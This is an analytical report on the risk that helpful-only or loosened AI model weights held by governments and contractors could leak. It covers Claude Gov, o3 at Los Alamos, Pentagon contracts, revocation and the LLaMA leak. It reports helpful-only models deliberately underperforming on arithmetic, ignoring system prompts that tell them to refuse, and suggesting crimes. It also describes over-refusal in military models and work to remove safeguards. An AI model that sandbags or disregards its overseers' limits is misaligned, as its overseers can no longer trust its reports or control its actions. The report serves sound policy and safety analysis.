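# Proliferation risk from helpful-only AI model weights held by governments and contractors

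## Model weights, safety training and the proliferation argument

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Proliferation, in arms control, is the spread of weapons and the means of making them. For AI, the term refers to the spread of a model's weights beyond their authorised holders. A helpful-only model is a version trained to carry out requests, with little or no training to refuse harmful ones. The proliferation risk takes a particular form when a government agency or one of its contractors holds the weights of such a model.

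Military and intelligence users have practical reasons to want a model that refuses less. An ordinary commercial model may refuse to help their analysts read classified files about weapons or their cyber units study ways into other people's networks. A developer can respond by giving these users permissions while leaving the model unchanged, or by changing the weights so that the model stops refusing. The case against changing the weights is that it creates a file that someone can steal, leak or copy, and that nobody can take back. Government custody of ordinary frontier weights (those of the most capable current models) is on the public record, but government custody of helpful-only weights is still a hypothesis.

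### What a copy of the weights is good for

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. The final weights are then saved in a file.

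Running the model requires that file, software that specifies how the layers fit together, and chips with enough memory. The computer converts a user's text into numbers, processes them through the layers, picks a likely next fragment of text, and repeats. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, but running the model would require more than a dozen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

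A thief who copies the weights file avoids the time and expense of developing the model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Most users have access to a model but not custody of its weights. They send text to servers run by the developer or a cloud company and get text back, and the developer can watch for misuse, change the rules or close the account. Custody is physical or administrative control of a copy of the weights. An agency with full control of a copy can run, alter and duplicate it without anyone's permission. Developers of open-weight models give custody to anyone who downloads the weights.

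### How a model comes to refuse

The first stage of training, pre-training, feeds the network billions or trillions of examples and yields a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to answer requests or decline them. In post-training, developers train the model further on example conversations, then reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they do not. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. Some developers write down how they want the model to behave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does so in *Claude's Constitution*, written for its mainline, general-access models. Anthropic adds that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the document.

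The tendency to decline a question about nerve agents, which a model learns in safety training, is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of chemistry. The file contains no separate list of banned topics that an engineer could delete.

Refusals can also come from sources other than safety training. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a paper by researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows AI safety research programs, describes open base models that were trained to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics. Some of the resulting models still often refused harmful requests. One plausible reason is that internet text now contains many refusals by AI assistants. Leaving out safety training is therefore not always enough, and a developer who wants a model without refusals may have to train against them.

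### Three layers that a developer can loosen

The weights are the deepest layer at which a model's refusals can be changed. Further training can make the model refuse less, and the changes are saved as a new weights file or as an addition to the old one.

Instructions also affect how a model responds to harmful requests. A developer or customer can place text, known as a system prompt, ahead of the user's message to tell the model who is asking and what it may do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which covers tests before release, reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors. The model handled such requests better on Anthropic's own website, where a system prompt carries safety instructions. Instructions can presumably also make a model more willing to answer harmful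 requests, for instance by telling it that its user is a cleared analyst.

External safeguards run outside the model. Classifiers scan requests and answers and block those that look like help with, for example, a biological weapon. Account checks restrict who can use the model, and monitoring looks for patterns of abuse. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights and differ only in these safeguards. Fable, which is open to everyone, has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version, and in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) it invited organisations to apply for the looser configuration through two verification programmes.

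The Mythos arrangement is a context permission, meaning an instruction, account setting or policy exemption that lets certain users do more without changing the model's weights. Anthropic can end it by changing a setting on its own servers.

Developers' terms can blur these layers. In the system card, Anthropic describes both Mythos 5.1 and a separate helpful-only version as having no safeguards. Yet Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, which suggests it had safety training. The difference matters if weights are stolen, because someone who copies an ordinary model's weights also gets its safety training, but not the system prompt, classifiers or account checks.

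### Helpful-only models and why developers make them

Developers usually train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes a helpful-only model as one trained instead "to comply with all requests regardless of ethics or harm". The term refers to the weights, so it does not cover an ordinary model that a user has tricked into answering or one running with its classifiers switched off. An open-weight model may be helpful-only or may have had full safety training. "Loosened weights" is a broader term for any weights changed so that the model refuses less, and helpful-only weights are the extreme case.

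The main reason to build a helpful-only model is to measure dangerous capabilities. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a weapon learns little if the model refuses to answer. *The Safety Gap Toolkit (2025)*, a set of tools for testing open models, estimates a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying the share of harmful requests it complies with by its accuracy on a proxy test of dangerous knowledge. For example, a hypothetical model that is 70% accurate and complies with 5% of harmful requests scores 0.035. If removing its safeguards raises compliance to 95%, it scores 0.665, though its accuracy is unchanged. The toolkit calls the difference between the two scores the "safety gap".

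Anthropic ran into this problem with Mythos 5.1. One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Refusals lowered the scores on several of the relevant tests, so Anthropic took some of the results from an earlier helpful-only snapshot of the model. The reported scores on two long virology tasks in this group were 0.81 and 0.87, and the company considers a score above 0.80 notable. A few refusals could have pushed the first score below 0.80.

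Developers can test a model's capabilities without a helpful-only version. OpenAI, for example, counts refusals as successes in some of its tests, which gives an upper bound on what the model can do. *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes the explanation of this method in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, and treats a few large jumps in the scores as probable artefacts of it. An upper bound is safe to plan around, but it does not distinguish a model that refuses to give an answer it knows from one that could not answer at all.

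Helpful-only models are also useful in AI research, because an ordinary model might resist tasks such as training a new model to hold different values.

Neither use obviously requires a government to hold the weights. Anthropic has outside evaluators test versions of its models with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and they can do that work through temporary access to a hosted model. This testing does mean that helpful-only weights already exist inside at least one leading company, whether or not governments hold any.

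Helpful-only models also do not always behave as the label implies. The MATS and Anthropic Fellows researchers examined helpful-only versions of three Claude models and two altered versions of Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful prompts. One of the Qwen versions, Jinx, suggested dangerous or criminal acts in reply to innocuous questions. When a good score would interfere with a goal it had been given, the helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly on simple arithmetic much more often than the ordinary version did. This is a drawback because helpful-only models are used mainly for measurement.

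Most of these models kept helping with harmful requests even when a system prompt told them to refuse, although they obeyed other system prompts. This may be the most relevant result for a government user, because an agency that wanted a permissive model for one team and a restricted one for everyone else could not rely on such instructions to restore the limits. The problem seems partly fixable, since models followed these instructions better when the researchers trained them on a written description of how a helpful-only model should behave.

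### Government models that merely refuse less

In June 2025 Anthropic announced a set of models for American agencies that do classified work. According to *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, they "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and went through the same safety testing as every other Claude model. The announcement doesn't specify whether Anthropic retrained the weights or changed the instructions, though the phrase "custom set" suggests retraining. If so, the retraining loosened the models' refusals only mildly. A model that accepts classified material may still refuse to design a pathogen, and nothing in the announcement supports calling these models helpful-only.

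In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its contract with the US defence department did not include "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. The company said it would serve the department only through the cloud and would run and update its own classifiers. It also asserted that other AI companies had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, the written rules about what a customer may do.

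That assertion is weak evidence that anyone has handed over a helpful-only model. OpenAI was defending a disputed contract and did not say which companies it meant, and "guardrails" could refer to classifiers, instructions or weights.

### The argument in five premises

The proliferation argument says that governments should get their permissive models by some route other than loosened weights. It rests on five premises.

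1. Governments and contractors hold loosened weights, or will hold them.
2. Nobody can recall a copy that gets out, whereas a developer can withdraw a permission.
3. These holders cannot reliably keep the file.
4. A stolen loosened copy does more harm than a stolen ordinary copy.
5. Other arrangements give most of the benefit with less of this risk.

Each of the five premises can fail independently, with different consequences. If no government holds loosened weights or is going to, the argument is a warning about a choice that nobody is making. The second half of the premise about recall may fail on an air-gapped network (one with no connection to outside networks), where a developer might be unable to withdraw even a permission without the agency's help.

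A developer that keeps a helpful-only copy of a model for testing already runs some risk of losing it, so the premise about safekeeping depends on how much risk each additional holder adds.

An obvious objection to the premise about harm is that attackers could take an ordinary model and fine-tune away its safety measures to get a helpful-only model, as Banerjee notes in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a list of motives for theft. How much this weakens the premise depends on what the agency would otherwise use. Suppose a copy escapes from an agency with probability p, and an escaped copy causes harm L if it is loosened and O if it is ordinary. If the agency would otherwise hold ordinary weights and loosen only the instructions, choosing loosened weights adds p × (L − O) to the expected harm. If the developer would otherwise host the model and the agency would hold no weights, that choice adds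 p × L.

If L and O are equal, the first quantity is zero but the second is not. The remaining objection is to government custody of any frontier weights, whether or not they are helpful-only.

The premise about alternatives concerns benefits as well as risks. Agencies may have work that an ordinary model will not do, whatever permissions it is given, or networks that no outside company can serve. A government might then accept the danger even if the other four premises describe it correctly.

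## Which agencies and contractors hold frontier model weights

The proliferation argument starts from the premise that governments and contractors hold loosened weights, or will hold them. Most public accounts of military AI describe which models an agency can use, which doesn't establish where the weights are. For example, the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) reports in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that more than 1.3 million US defence personnel had used its AI portal, GenAI.mil, by May 2026. Those people can use the models but do not hold the weights.

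### Four places a copy can sit

Copying the weights requires access to a machine or drive that holds them. An administrator with full rights over the system could copy them, as could someone able to carry off the storage or an intruder using an administrator's account. The arrangement for holding the weights determines who employs the administrators and the people with physical access to the storage.

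| Arrangement | Where the file sits | Who could copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Model hosted by its developer | Servers that the developer owns or rents | The developer's staff, and possibly staff of the company that owns the servers |
| Government cloud run by a contractor | A cloud company's data centre reserved for government work | The cloud company's administrators, and the developer's staff if they maintain the model there |
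| Copy on an agency's own machines | The agency's computer centre | The agency's administrators, or those of a firm that runs the site |
| Copy on field equipment | A laptop, vehicle, drone or server at a base | Anyone who maintains the equipment, steals it or captures it |

Encryption can limit who is able to read the weights, but the chips must have them in unencrypted form to run the model. An agency that uses a developer's servers or a contractor's cloud can normally use the model without holding its weights. A cloud company's copy is still within the scope of this report, which covers weights held by contractors as well as governments.

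### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

The best-documented copy on a government site is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs and maintains nuclear weapons. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Under the plan in OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would install the model with Microsoft, and scientists at Los Alamos and two other nuclear laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. The plan also included safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances and a "careful and selective review of use cases".

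That May, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed security brought the weights of the o3 model to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April report for Vox by Joshua Keating (2026). The laboratory's computers are not connected to the wider internet. Scientists use the model from their desktops, much as the public uses ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Keating that demand was immediately overwhelming.

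At first they used it for many kinds of research. In August the laboratory moved Venado to a classified network for weapons work, which cut off several other projects. The machine simulates how a weapon would behave under unusual stress, using data from more than 1,000 past nuclear tests.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that Venado was running o3 "after moving to a classified network earlier this year", which suggests that Venado moved before the model was installed. But if Keating has the order right, the weights were on Venado for about three months before it joined the classified network.

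Three laboratories use the model, but the file needs to be at only one of them. Venado's administrators are best placed to copy it. Los Alamos is run by a private contractor, Triad National Security, on behalf of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The government has custody in the sense that it owns the machine and the site, but a contractor has day-to-day control.

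Neither Keating nor the laboratory describes what happened to the drives in the briefcases, or whether OpenAI kept technical control of the copy, for example by holding encryption keys. Neither indicates that OpenAI made o3 less likely to refuse requests. The planned work includes studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats, and an ordinary model might well refuse some questions on these subjects. The laboratory may tolerate those refusals or may have instructions that reduce them. The case is therefore good evidence that the laboratory holds frontier weights, but it provides no evidence that they are helpful-only.

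More copies of model weights may follow, since Los Alamos planned to start up two more supercomputers designed for AI, Mission and Vision, in the summer of 2026. One is for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science.

### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement with the defence department

Nine months after the delivery to Los Alamos, OpenAI described a much more restrictive agreement with a different department, the Department of War. The February 2026 agreement covers classified work but is "cloud-only". OpenAI wrote that it would not provide models without safety training or put its models on edge devices, meaning equipment in the field. It kept "full discretion" over its safeguards and said that cleared OpenAI engineers would help the government use the system. On 2 March it added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need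 a new agreement before using its services.

The two cases are consistent, since Los Alamos belongs to the Energy Department. They show that a developer's terms for one customer don't reliably indicate where all its weights are.

OpenAI said it refused edge deployment because models on such devices might be used to run autonomous lethal weapons. Although that concern is about how the models are used, the restriction also keeps the weights off equipment that an enemy could capture.

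The term "cloud-only" does not specify whose computers hold the weights. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so a model that serves one generally has to run on hardware inside it. OpenAI does not name the cloud operator in its account. If the operator is another company, its administrators might be able to copy the weights even though the defence department never takes custody of them. OpenAI can still run its classifiers there, but these protect against misuse by the model's users and do not stop an administrator from copying the weights.

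### Other frontier models on classified networks

In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (the owner of xAI, which makes the Grok models), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the startup Reflection. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Some of the companies were still finalising contracts at the time, and the department did not say when the models would be available. We therefore can't tell from this list of companies with permission to deploy how many copies of the models existed.

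There could still be many copies. A model available at both levels probably needs a separate copy on each network, and a model that two cloud companies offer needs a copy with each.

The agreements also include open-weight models. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that working with open-source suppliers was a new effort and that the department wanted a diverse supply after relying too heavily on one partner. Anyone can download these models, so stealing an agency's unmodified copy would not spread them further.

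Unclassified use has grown separately. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil in August 2026. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data.

Michael was evidently referring to Anthropic, which supplied classified networks before most of its rivals. Its deployments are the clearest example of a contractor-run cloud holding model weights. Anthropic states on its support site that Claude is available in the Secret region of Amazon Web Services, at Impact Level 6, through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Anthropic's *Claude for government* says the Claude Gov models are available for classified environments on Amazon's cloud. A person familiar with Claude Gov said that it could operate at the top secret level, according to Nextgov/FCW's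 *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). In these deployments, Amazon's administrators are the people who could most obviously access the weights. If Anthropic produced Claude Gov by retraining, which its announcement suggests but does not confirm, a contractor's cloud already holds frontier weights with mildly loosened restrictions.

The military also used Claude on classified networks through Maven, a set of software tools made by Palantir. Palantir may not have held the weights, because a company's software can use a model that runs in someone else's cloud.

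Anthropic then fell out with the defence department over limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products. A federal judge ruled in August that the designation was illegal.

The NSA nevertheless used Anthropic's more powerful Mythos model during the dispute. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency was among roughly 40 organisations with access to a preview version. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in May the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, authorised the NSA to continue using an Anthropic model because of a chip shortage. According to The Decoder, citing the New York Times, intelligence agencies lacked enough of NVIDIA's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Mythos could run on older chips, which made it the only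 quick option for the NSA's classified networks.

The chip shortage suggests that Mythos was running, or was going to run, on hardware reserved for the intelligence agencies, because an agency that only sent requests to a developer's servers would not need its own chips. The shortage does not show whether NSA employees or a cloud contractor administered that hardware. Anthropic also says it has no "kill switch" for its AI in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), which would be consistent with a copy running outside the company's control.

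In June, some NSA analysts lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, after the administration restricted its export. A source told Defense One that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). The older versions may have been on local machines and the newer one on Anthropic's, but two separate contracts would also explain the difference in access. By 1 July the government was preparing to lift the restriction, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

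### Equipment in the field

No frontier model is publicly known to be running on field equipment. Size is one obstacle, since the largest models need many chips. But a model with 20 billion weights takes up only 20 gigabytes at one byte per weight, and a well-equipped laptop can run it.

Some weapons already carry other kinds of AI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a New York Times report on fully autonomous drones guided by machine-learning software on NVIDIA chips. Whoever recovers the wreck of such a drone may also recover the model weights on it. The example shows how weights can leave a military's custody, but it doesn't show how dangerous the loss of a frontier model would be, because software that steers a drone has little in common with a general-purpose model that could help design a pathogen.

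### What the deals specify about refusals

The defence department asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates" in an amendment to a 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million. Biddle (2026) published the contract text, obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

Whether OpenAI accepted the clause is disputed. The company says that the text was an early draft, that it rejected the language and that the signed contract omits it. But The Intercept had requested only final documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later and said the department needed more time to look into it. By OpenAI's own account, the department proposed the wording, so the demand itself is well established.

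"Minimal refusal rates" describes a result and leaves the method open, and only retraining would create loosened weights.

Google agreed to broader terms than OpenAI says OpenAI accepted. Google's April 2026 deal allows the department to use Gemini in classified settings for "all lawful use", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which credits The Information with the original report. At the government's request, Google must also "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters", in wording quoted by 9to5Google. The company cannot veto lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the commitment to modify filters, Fortune (2026) reported.

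"Settings and filters" most naturally means safeguards outside the model, which Google can adjust without changing the weights. The phrase is loose enough that a government lawyer might argue that it covers more, but it is not evidence that Google has retrained Gemini to stop refusing requests.

Much less is known about xAI. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages on the department's deals with four AI developers, but the only classified-network contract in those pages was OpenAI's. An OpenAI amendment dated 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The xAI and Google documents have no such section, but this is weak evidence that their terms are looser, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts.

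### Who has worked with helpful-only versions

No government is publicly known to hold the weights of a helpful-only frontier model. The closest documented contact is through testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates models with their developers' agreement, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers "frequently provide" CAISI with models that have "reduced or removed safeguards".

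That phrase could refer to a helpful-only model or an ordinary one with its classifiers switched off. "Provide" is just as unclear, because a developer can give testers an account on its own servers or send them the weights, and the announcement doesn't specify who hosts the models.

CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government may take part. A developer could run the model for such a test in a cleared cloud, but it might also have to install a copy of the weights on government machines. If any agency holds helpful-only frontier weights, a classified evaluation is a likely way it got them. Nothing on the public record shows that an agency has obtained weights this way.

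The clearest case outside the United States also involves access. The NSA's British counterparts have said they can use Mythos through the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models. Axios's report does not suggest that the institute or the intelligence agencies hold the model's weights, or that their version is helpful-only.

EdgeRunner AI, a contractor that builds models for the armed forces, has already modified a model's weights to reduce refusals in military use, though the model was much smaller than frontier models. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), its researchers had US Army veterans write 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model might treat as unsafe, then tested 31 public models on them. Several models refused more than 95% of the questions.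 Some of Anthropic's models returned blank answers to some questions, probably because of external safeguards, which the researchers thought would be fairly easy to remove for a military customer.

EdgeRunner's own military model, built on a small open-weight model from OpenAI, also refused nearly all the questions. After the company altered its weights to reduce refusals, the model answered most of them and lost little accuracy on other military tasks. It still refused a substantial minority, so it was not a helpful-only model.

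The experiment shows that a contractor has held loosened weights, but not that an agency has. It also shows how the premise could come true without any leading developer's agreement, since a contractor can start from weights that anyone may download. FitzGerald and colleagues argue for going further, by giving closed military models deeper specialised training with the goal of zero refusals.

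## Revoking a permission and recalling a copied file

The second premise of the proliferation argument is that a developer can withdraw a permission, but nobody can recall a copy of the weights that gets out. To test both claims, we have to ask who can revoke an arrangement, what they can revoke, and what remains afterwards.

The power to revoke may belong to the developer, the cloud company that runs the model, the agency that uses it, or a government that can give orders to any of them. That party may be able to cancel the legal right to use the model, withdraw permission to get certain kinds of answer, cut off all access, or take back the file. Having one of these powers doesn't imply having the others. A developer that cancels a customer's licence makes further use unlawful, but a customer that has the weights can still run the model. Revocation also doesn't remove answers that users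 have already saved.

### Withdrawing a permission on a hosted model

Suppose government virologists use a model on its developer's servers, under an exemption that lets them ask about dangerous pathogens. Each request carries an account's credentials. The developer's software looks up the account, adds the instructions that apply to it, selects the classifiers, and passes the text to the model. To end the exemption, an engineer edits the account's record, and the virologists' next request gets the ordinary instructions and classifiers. The weights stay the same, and the developer has no extra file to recall because the exemption never created one.

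Hosted access can end quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

Anthropic controlled the service, so it could suspend access quickly, but it didn't know enough about its users to do so precisely. The suspension was also easy to undo, because Anthropic did not need to send anyone a new file when the government prepared to lift the restriction a few weeks later.

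### Trying to recall a file

A thief who copies a weights file leaves the original in place, unlike one who steals a rifle from an armoury, so the owner may learn of the theft late or never. An owner who does learn of it has to find every copy, get each holder to erase it, and confirm that no holder made another copy before erasing theirs.

Even a very good investigation would probably fail to erase every copy of the weights. Suppose there are 20 copies and investigators have an independent 90% chance of finding and erasing each one. Their chance of erasing all 20 is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. A single surviving copy can be duplicated again, and in practice investigators would rarely know how many copies existed.

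Altered copies make the search harder. Investigators can search for a file by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents, but they will find only exact duplicates. A holder who compresses the weights or trains them further gets a file with a different fingerprint and much the same abilities. *Public Safety*, a chapter by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, on models whose weights anyone can download, concludes that nobody can feasibly reverse a release of weights. It also warns that altered versions can spread without the developer's knowledge.

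NTIA was writing about deliberate publication, and a theft may result in fewer copies. Police might arrest an insider who still has the only stolen drive. A foreign intelligence service would have reason not to share its copy, so few copies might exist, but they would be held where American court orders have no force. Recall is therefore sometimes possible, but the owner can seldom be sure that it has worked.

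### The LLaMA leak of 2023

The best-known leak of a language model's weights involved Meta's LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the files to researchers who applied and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link for downloading them through BitTorrent. People who download a file through BitTorrent also send pieces of it to one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

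Meta asked websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to take down copies and download tools. Such requests can remove web pages but not the files on people's own drives. Within about another week, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that could run a compressed LLaMA model on a laptop. Meta still had its legal rights under the unchanged licence, but it no longer had a practical way to control who used the models.

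The files apparently leaked through someone with approved access, not through a break-in at Meta. Each additional authorised holder was therefore another possible source of a leak, and the same concern applies when governments hold model weights.

The LLaMA leak is weak evidence of how well a determined owner could recall copied files. Meta had little reason to keep hunting for old copies, because it had already sent the files to many researchers and in July 2023 published a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The leak is also weak evidence of the harm a stolen frontier model could do, because the LLaMA models were far less capable than current ones.

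### Claude on classified networks

In at least one important deployment, the developer cannot withdraw a permission, although the second half of the premise assumes it can. Newsday reported that Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington, in a 96-page filing in April 2026, that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is running in classified military networks. Anthropic had an interest in appearing powerless, because it was fighting the defence department's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk, and the department's case relied partly on the fear that Anthropic would interfere with its own product.

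The claim held up in a parallel lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic's part in the deployment ends once it provides the model to the department or a prime contractor. It can't see the department's prompts, and it can't access, alter or shut down the running model. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model rather than patch the old one, and the department and its cloud providers test the replacement before they approve it.

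Much of this account comes from a declaration by Anthropic's own head of public-sector business. But the government had a strong reason to contradict him, and it backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door. The account is therefore fairly reliable for these deployments, though it doesn't show that other developers have given up the same control. OpenAI, for example, says it will run its own classifiers under its cloud-only agreement with the department.

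Anthropic has just as little access to its safeguards on Claude Gov. One of them gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the safeguard can't block anything. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Those two prohibitions existed only in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

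If Anthropic had granted the department a wider permission and later regretted it, the company could have gone to court or refused to supply future models, but it could not have changed how the copy on the classified network behaved. The department and its cloud contractors controlled that copy, because whoever runs the machine can rewrite the instructions, close accounts or delete the weights.

Customers used that power in early 2026. The defence department's March order gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Civilian agencies moved faster after President Trump told them on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles the government's human resources, blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Deleting a file takes little time, so the defence department probably set a longer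 deadline because many of its tools depended on Claude.

A custodian's power to revoke still has limits. The agency has to know where all its copies are, including backups, and the developer has to take the agency's word that it has deleted them.

### Why a military may not want a vendor to have a switch

Under the second premise, a developer's ability to withdraw a permission is a safety feature, but the defence department's leaders saw it as a threat. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, wrote in the memorandum justifying the designation that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions.

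Michael relied on two incidents. At a meeting in December 2025, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

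Neither incident involved interference with the software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Michael had not identified any step Anthropic took to stop the operation. Nobody disputed that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) also promised a smooth transition to another provider if the department dropped Claude.

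But the military's concern doesn't depend on whether Anthropic deserved suspicion. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs it to work during that operation, and a vendor may change its policies, go bankrupt or receive a court order. An enemy who gained control of a remote switch could turn the model off at a critical moment. The switch would also need a channel from the vendor to the model, which an air-gapped network is built to prevent. The risk of losing access is real, as the export order in June showed when NSA analysts lost a tool because of a dispute between their own government and a supplier. Commanders want a copy that no outsider can switch off, but such a copy is dangerous if stolen because the vendor can't disable it.

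The courts have so far split on the designation. Lin ruled in August that it was unlawful retaliation and did not fit the statute, which targets adversaries who sabotage or subvert military systems. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one under a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

The majority's ruling did not depend on Anthropic having a kill switch. Judge Gregory Katsas said at the May hearing that the department would be concerned even without one, because the model is unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In the ruling, Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing national-security functions, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can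 label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber", as quoted by Bot Mutiny.

A developer that can't change or disable a running copy can still refuse to supply the next model, or train it to refuse more, though this leverage works more slowly than an off switch. Lin's answer was that the department tests new models and decides when to deploy them. That protects it from a bad replacement but doesn't guarantee a good one. A thief won't get updates from the developer either, but the developer has no relationship with the thief to use as leverage.

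The D.C. Circuit's ruling may also discourage developers from keeping any power to revoke. The majority read "manipulate" in the statute as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it, with no bad motive required. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, criticizes this reading. Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that a contractor would now count as a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. If she is right, the department would have grounds to exclude a vendor that puts a remote switch on a government system.

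The ruling leaves the designation in force for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

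### Loosened weights that stay with the developer

A developer that retrains a model to refuse less can still revoke access to it until it hands over custody of the weights. It could keep the new weights on its own servers and let an agency send requests to them. It could then withdraw the retrained model about as easily as it could cancel an exemption on a hosted model, by sending the agency's requests to the ordinary model instead.

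Cancelling an exemption leaves only the ordinary weights on the server, whereas withdrawing a loosened model leaves a second file that the developer must guard or erase. The developer knows where it put that file and can erase it with some confidence, but erasing it does not remove copies that others have already made. If the developer already keeps a helpful-only version for testing, as Anthropic has done, the second file may add little risk.

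### An ordinary model stolen from an agency

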